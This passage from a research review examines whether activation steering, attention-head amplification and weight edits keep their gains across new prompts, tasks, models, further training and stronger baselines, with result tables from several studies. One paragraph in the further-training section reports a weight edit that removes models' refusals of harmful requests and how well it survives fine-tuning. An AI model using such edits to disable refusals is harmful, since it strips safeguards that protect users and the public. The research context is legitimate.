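A gain that passes the controls and does little damage elsewhere may still hold only on questions much like those used to tune it. Researchers can test this by changing one thing at a time, starting with the questions and ending with the model. Most amplification studies stop after the first two or three steps, and much of the evidence on the harder steps comes from work on steering. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024) changed the prompts around the questions, and Glass, Tucker and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026) trained edited models further.

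| What is new | Study | Result | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the same templates | Prakash and colleagues | Gains of 4 to 11 points | The model hasn't just memorised particular answers |
| Templates, or problems written separately | Fan and colleagues | Best edit gained 6.6 points | The change isn't tied to a few problem structures |
| Benchmark | Dutta and colleagues | Gains of 1 to 15 points | It isn't tied to one dataset's style |
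| Prompt format | Tan and colleagues | Steering often still worked, but less well | It doesn't depend on the text around the question |
| Task | Lee and colleagues | Worked on a similar task, poorly on a different one | It strengthens something several tasks use |
| Model | Sinii and colleagues | −34% to 94% of the usual gain | Related models share the direction |
| Weights, after further training | Glass and colleagues | From none of the effect to all of it | Ordinary updates don't undo it |

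The order is approximate. For example, GSM-Plus is a new benchmark, but it consists of altered GSM8K problems, and rewording a prompt may change a model's behaviour more than switching from GSM8K to GSM-Plus does.

Raw gains are hard to compare between levels, because some settings leave more room for improvement. It helps to compare the old intervention with one fitted to the new setting. Let $A_0$ be the unmodified model's accuracy in the new setting, $A_{\text{old}}$ its accuracy with the intervention carried over unchanged, and $A_{\text{new}}$ its accuracy with a refitted one. The share of the gain that carries over is

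$$R = \frac{A_{\text{old}} - A_0}{A_{\text{new}} - A_0}$$

Several of the studies below use a version of this ratio, which becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. If refitting gains 1 point and the old intervention happens to gain 3, then *R* = 3, though both gains may be noise.

### New prompts

Tan and colleagues used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single trait of a chatbot. Only one of the two options in each question shows the trait. For each set, they computed a steering vector from the average difference in the residual stream between the two options. They then added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how far the trait option's logit exceeded the other option's. The slope of a line fitted to the seven logit differences measures how well the vector works. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the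 trait option.

The slope varied widely between questions, even without any change to the prompt. In several sets, it was negative for almost half of the questions. Some of the variation came from the option labels. The researchers labeled the trait option A as often as B, but some vectors still worked much better with one letter than the other. A study that reports multiple-choice accuracy can check for this by reporting the gain separately for each correct letter.

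They then added instructions to show more or less of the trait, either in the system message (standing instructions that come before the conversation) or in the user's prompt. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts tended to work well with the new ones, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. But steering was weaker on average with the new prompts, especially on Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't measure this drop because it compares only the order of the datasets, which would stay the same if every vector lost half its strength.

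Steering vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem for anyone trying to correct a model, because the prompts that most need steering are those where it behaves differently.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two warning signs that a researcher can check before steering. Each pair of training examples has its own difference vector, and steering is less reliable when these vectors point in different directions. It is also less reliable when the activations for the two behaviours overlap instead of forming separate clusters. COMPASS uses right and wrong attempts at mathematics, which don't come in matched pairs, so only the overlap check applies directly.

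A steering vector from one setting can fail in another either because that vector is wrong for the new setting or because no vector of this kind works there. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave three models questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and steered the models to mention the hint in their reasoning.

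Only the largest model, Gemma-3-12B, responded reliably to the vectors. Vectors fitted to each benchmark made it mention the professor more often, by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6 on GPQA. Gemma-3-4B hardly responded. On the larger model, vectors fitted to one kind of hint worked about as well on another kind as vectors fitted to that second kind. The size of the effect depended mostly on where the researchers applied the vector and much less on where they had fitted it, so refitting would have fixed few of the failures. The researchers aimed to increase openness rather than accuracy, and accuracy fell by as much as 7 points.

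### Components that several tasks share

An intervention is more likely to help with a new task if the model uses the same components for it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model completes sentences like the Mark-and-Rebecca example. In the other, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. The paper used a form of activation patching that follows individual connections between heads to find a circuit for each task. The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these were in both.

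The main difference between the two tasks was in the behaviour of four attention heads. In the name task, three of them directed later copying heads away from the repeated name, and the fourth lowered that name's logit. GPT-2 Medium always got the name task right. In the colour task, it always chose one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the correct one only 49.6% of the time. The three directing heads were also active in the colour task, but they attended to all the colours, so their signal didn't distinguish the correct colour from the other two.

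Merullo and colleagues forced the four heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no correct answer became wrong. The later copying heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for the name task. This result is strong evidence that the two tasks share components, but the method isn't a practical way to improve accuracy because it requires knowing which two colours are wrong.

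The three directing heads slightly hurt performance on the colour task before the researchers redirected them, so simply amplifying them by a factor that helps with names might have made performance on the colour task worse. Transfer is possible when tasks share a component, but that component also has to receive useful information on the new task.

Other tasks share much less. Merullo and colleagues give the example of a "greater-than" task, in which the model completes a sentence about a span of years with an end year that must be later than the start year. The published circuit for this task has essentially no heads in common with the name circuit in GPT-2-small. Li and colleagues found that heads for weighing evidence partly carried over from letter strings to English, and they conclude that "neither reuse nor failure should be presumed" in a new setting.

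### Heads that change from token to token

The useful heads may change even within one answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models repeat a random string hidden in a long text, and recorded which heads passed the standard token-matching test for retrieval heads at each step. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads passed at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 passed at some point.

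Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieved most often overall. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across the five models. They conclude that a fixed list misses much of the retrieval activity.

A milder conclusion seems to fit the numbers better. With 13 active heads and 20 on the list, the similarity can't exceed 13/20, or 0.65, even if the list includes every active head. A value of 0.35 means that roughly 8 or 9 of the 13 are on it. For each of the other models, the same calculation puts between 60% and 75% of the active heads on the list. When the researchers lengthened the list to 100 heads, the similarity fell to 0.12, which they take to mean that the longer list still misses most active heads.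 But the highest possible similarity for a list of that length is 0.13, so it must include about 95% of them.

Disabling the heads active at each step did far more damage than disabling the same number of heads from the fixed list. This comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them after seeing which heads had attended to the token the model was about to write.

A more practical test used the heads to choose which parts of the prompt a model could see while answering HotpotQA questions. At each step, a small network used the model's activations to predict the five most useful heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, 45.6% of answers were exactly correct with the predicted heads, compared with 39.8% with five fixed heads and 27.2% with random ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better, by 42.8% to 38.4%. On the other three models, the predicted heads did better by less than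 2 percentage points.

The evidence weakens the case for a very short fixed list of heads more than the case for fixed lists in general. Amplifying only 5 or 20 retrieval heads will miss some that matter at particular steps. Amplifying 100 would cover nearly all of them, but would also amplify many heads that aren't retrieving at that step, which could have side effects.

### New models

A researcher can carry a method over to a new model by repeating the whole procedure on it or by reusing the components or vectors from the old model.

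*Steering off Course* tested on a large scale whether gains carry over to other models. One method it tested was DoLa, which favours tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last. It reproduced DoLa's earlier gain on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, where LLaMA-7B's accuracy had risen from 26% to 32%. Of nine other models, one gained 3 points, five didn't change, and three lost between 2 and 5 points. DoLa relies on the right answer emerging gradually over the layers, but in these models the probabilities of the right and wrong answers tended to jump at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to tell them apart.

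The study also compared function vectors, which come from selected heads, with task vectors, which serve the same purpose but copy the whole residual stream at one layer. It covered 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families. The table shows the share of model-task combinations that reached a given fraction of the accuracy obtained with five examples.

| Fraction of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, original settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors |
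|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Even the figures in the middle column are optimistic, because the search tried many settings and each test set had only 50 word pairs. It covered eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, which makes 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. The best number of heads also varied greatly. On capitals, Mistral-7B needed 128 heads before the vector had any effect and kept improving up to 512, half of all its heads. The researchers found no feature of the models' architecture that explained the differences.

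Like output scaling, these methods depend on an assumption about where in a model a computation happens, so a gain on two or three models is weak evidence about a fourth. The same type of head can even have opposite effects in models from one family. In GPT-2 Small, some negative heads lower the logit of the correct name. Merullo and colleagues found that the negative head in GPT-2 Medium attends to the wrong name and lowers its logit, which makes it the most helpful head in the circuit. Weakening negative heads might therefore help GPT-2 Small but would harm GPT-2 Medium.

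Sinii and colleagues tested the second kind of transfer. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors for mathematics at every layer, then moved them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model. The values below are the ratio *R*, where 1 means the transferred vectors worked as well as the model's own.

| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
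|---|---|---|---|
| From base to instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| From instruction-tuned to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| From base to mathematical | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| From mathematical to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| From instruction-tuned to mathematical | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| From mathematical to instruction-tuned | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Most vectors taken from another model helped, but usually less than half as much as the model's own. At all three model sizes, vectors transferred better from the base model to its instruction-tuned version than in the reverse direction. Vectors from the math version of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the instruction-tuned model's score, even though both models were built from the same base model. Some of the successful transfer may come from a shared preference for certain opening words, since the last-layer vectors that Sinii and colleagues studied separately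 worked largely by making those words more likely.

### Further training

Su and colleagues found that SAMD selects mostly the same heads before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. If this holds, someone could update a model and still know which heads to scale. Glass and colleagues tested whether an edit made before an update keeps its effect afterward, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

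One of their edits is true amplification. They found a direction *d*, of length 1, that separates prompts asking for brief answers from prompts asking for long ones. They then changed every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^{\top} W$$

This multiplies the part of each output that lies along *d* by 1 + *a* and leaves the rest unchanged. Like output scaling, it can't add a signal the output doesn't already contain. The researchers then trained all the weights further, either on ordinary instructions with model answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning with a model that scores answers. The table gives the average length in tokens when a prompt asks for a brief summary.

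| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The effect persisted after reinforcement learning in every model. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept all of it, Qwen3-14B kept 29% and SOLAR lost it completely. The average was 73%, but the training data may have contributed to this by encouraging brevity itself, since two of the Llama models gave even shorter answers after fine-tuning. To rule this out for reinforcement learning, Glass and colleagues gave unedited models the same training. The unedited models' answers remained much longer, averaging 95.9 tokens compared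 with 59.4 for the edited models. They report no such comparison for supervised fine-tuning.

A second edit, which removed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, kept 98% of its effect after reinforcement learning but only 31% after supervised fine-tuning. About 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples contained refusals, which may have been enough to bring the behaviour back. Yet fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of either edit in the weights. The models seem to have learned to refuse in a way the edit doesn't block, so finding an edit intact in the weights doesn't show that it still works.

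These experiments measured brevity and refusal, and none of the main amplification studies retrained its model and then measured accuracy again. An arithmetic gain might fade if the new data mostly contain short answers without working, or stop mattering if the new training improves arithmetic by itself. A proper test would train the amplified and original models on the same data and check whether any difference in accuracy remains.

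Researchers can also steer a model while training it. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models of up to 7 billion parameters learned the steered behaviour and kept it in their weights after the steering vector was removed. The improvement also extended beyond the training data.

Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, could also undo an edit. Glass and colleagues did not test this, but they cite evidence that quantisation can restore knowledge that training had removed from a model. Small changes are the most likely to be lost. If rounding moves each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.01, about nine in ten weights changed by 0.001 will round to the same value as before. Multiplying a head's output weights by 1.4 changes each by 40%, which should be much safer. A user can also quantise the original weights and apply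 the factor while the model runs.

### Stronger baselines

A gain may also disappear because the unmodified model improves. The feature that He and colleagues steered in Llama-3.1-8B raised its GSM8K score about ten times as much with a direct-answer prompt as with a chain-of-thought prompt. Similarly, amplifying acoustic neurons helped Audio-Flamingo-3 far less after other researchers fine-tuned it to listen to the voice.

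The measured gain also depends on how the unmodified model picks its tokens. Sinii and colleagues compared their vectors with an unmodified model that sampled from its full probability distribution. On six mathematics benchmarks, the vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 11.7% to 25.8%. But greedy decoding without vectors reached 21.5%, which is about 70% of the same gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy decoding covered only 37% of the gain, so the vectors accounted for a much larger share.

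For models trained to reason at length, there is less evidence that gains carry over, and the results depend on what was causing the errors. The weight edits to the Qwen3.5 models helped largely because more answers finished within the token limit. DySCO is more encouraging because it helped Qwen3-8B with long documents only when the model wrote out its reasoning. Sinii and colleagues' vectors came within a percentage point of full reinforcement learning on both of their models (42.9% against 43.8% on Qwen, 25.8% against 26.4% on Llama). This suggests that the vectors and the training have much the same effect, so the vectors may add little to a model that has already had the training. Adding them to the fully trained models would show whether they improve accuracy further.

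Long answers bring a further risk, because a fixed factor or vector acts on every token, including those where it isn't needed. Nguyen et al. found that steering made incoherent or repetitive reasoning 2 to 3 percentage points more common. He et al. avoided the problem by steering only the first token. Comparing the two approaches on problems that need solutions of different lengths would show whether steering every token helps or gradually makes the answer worse.
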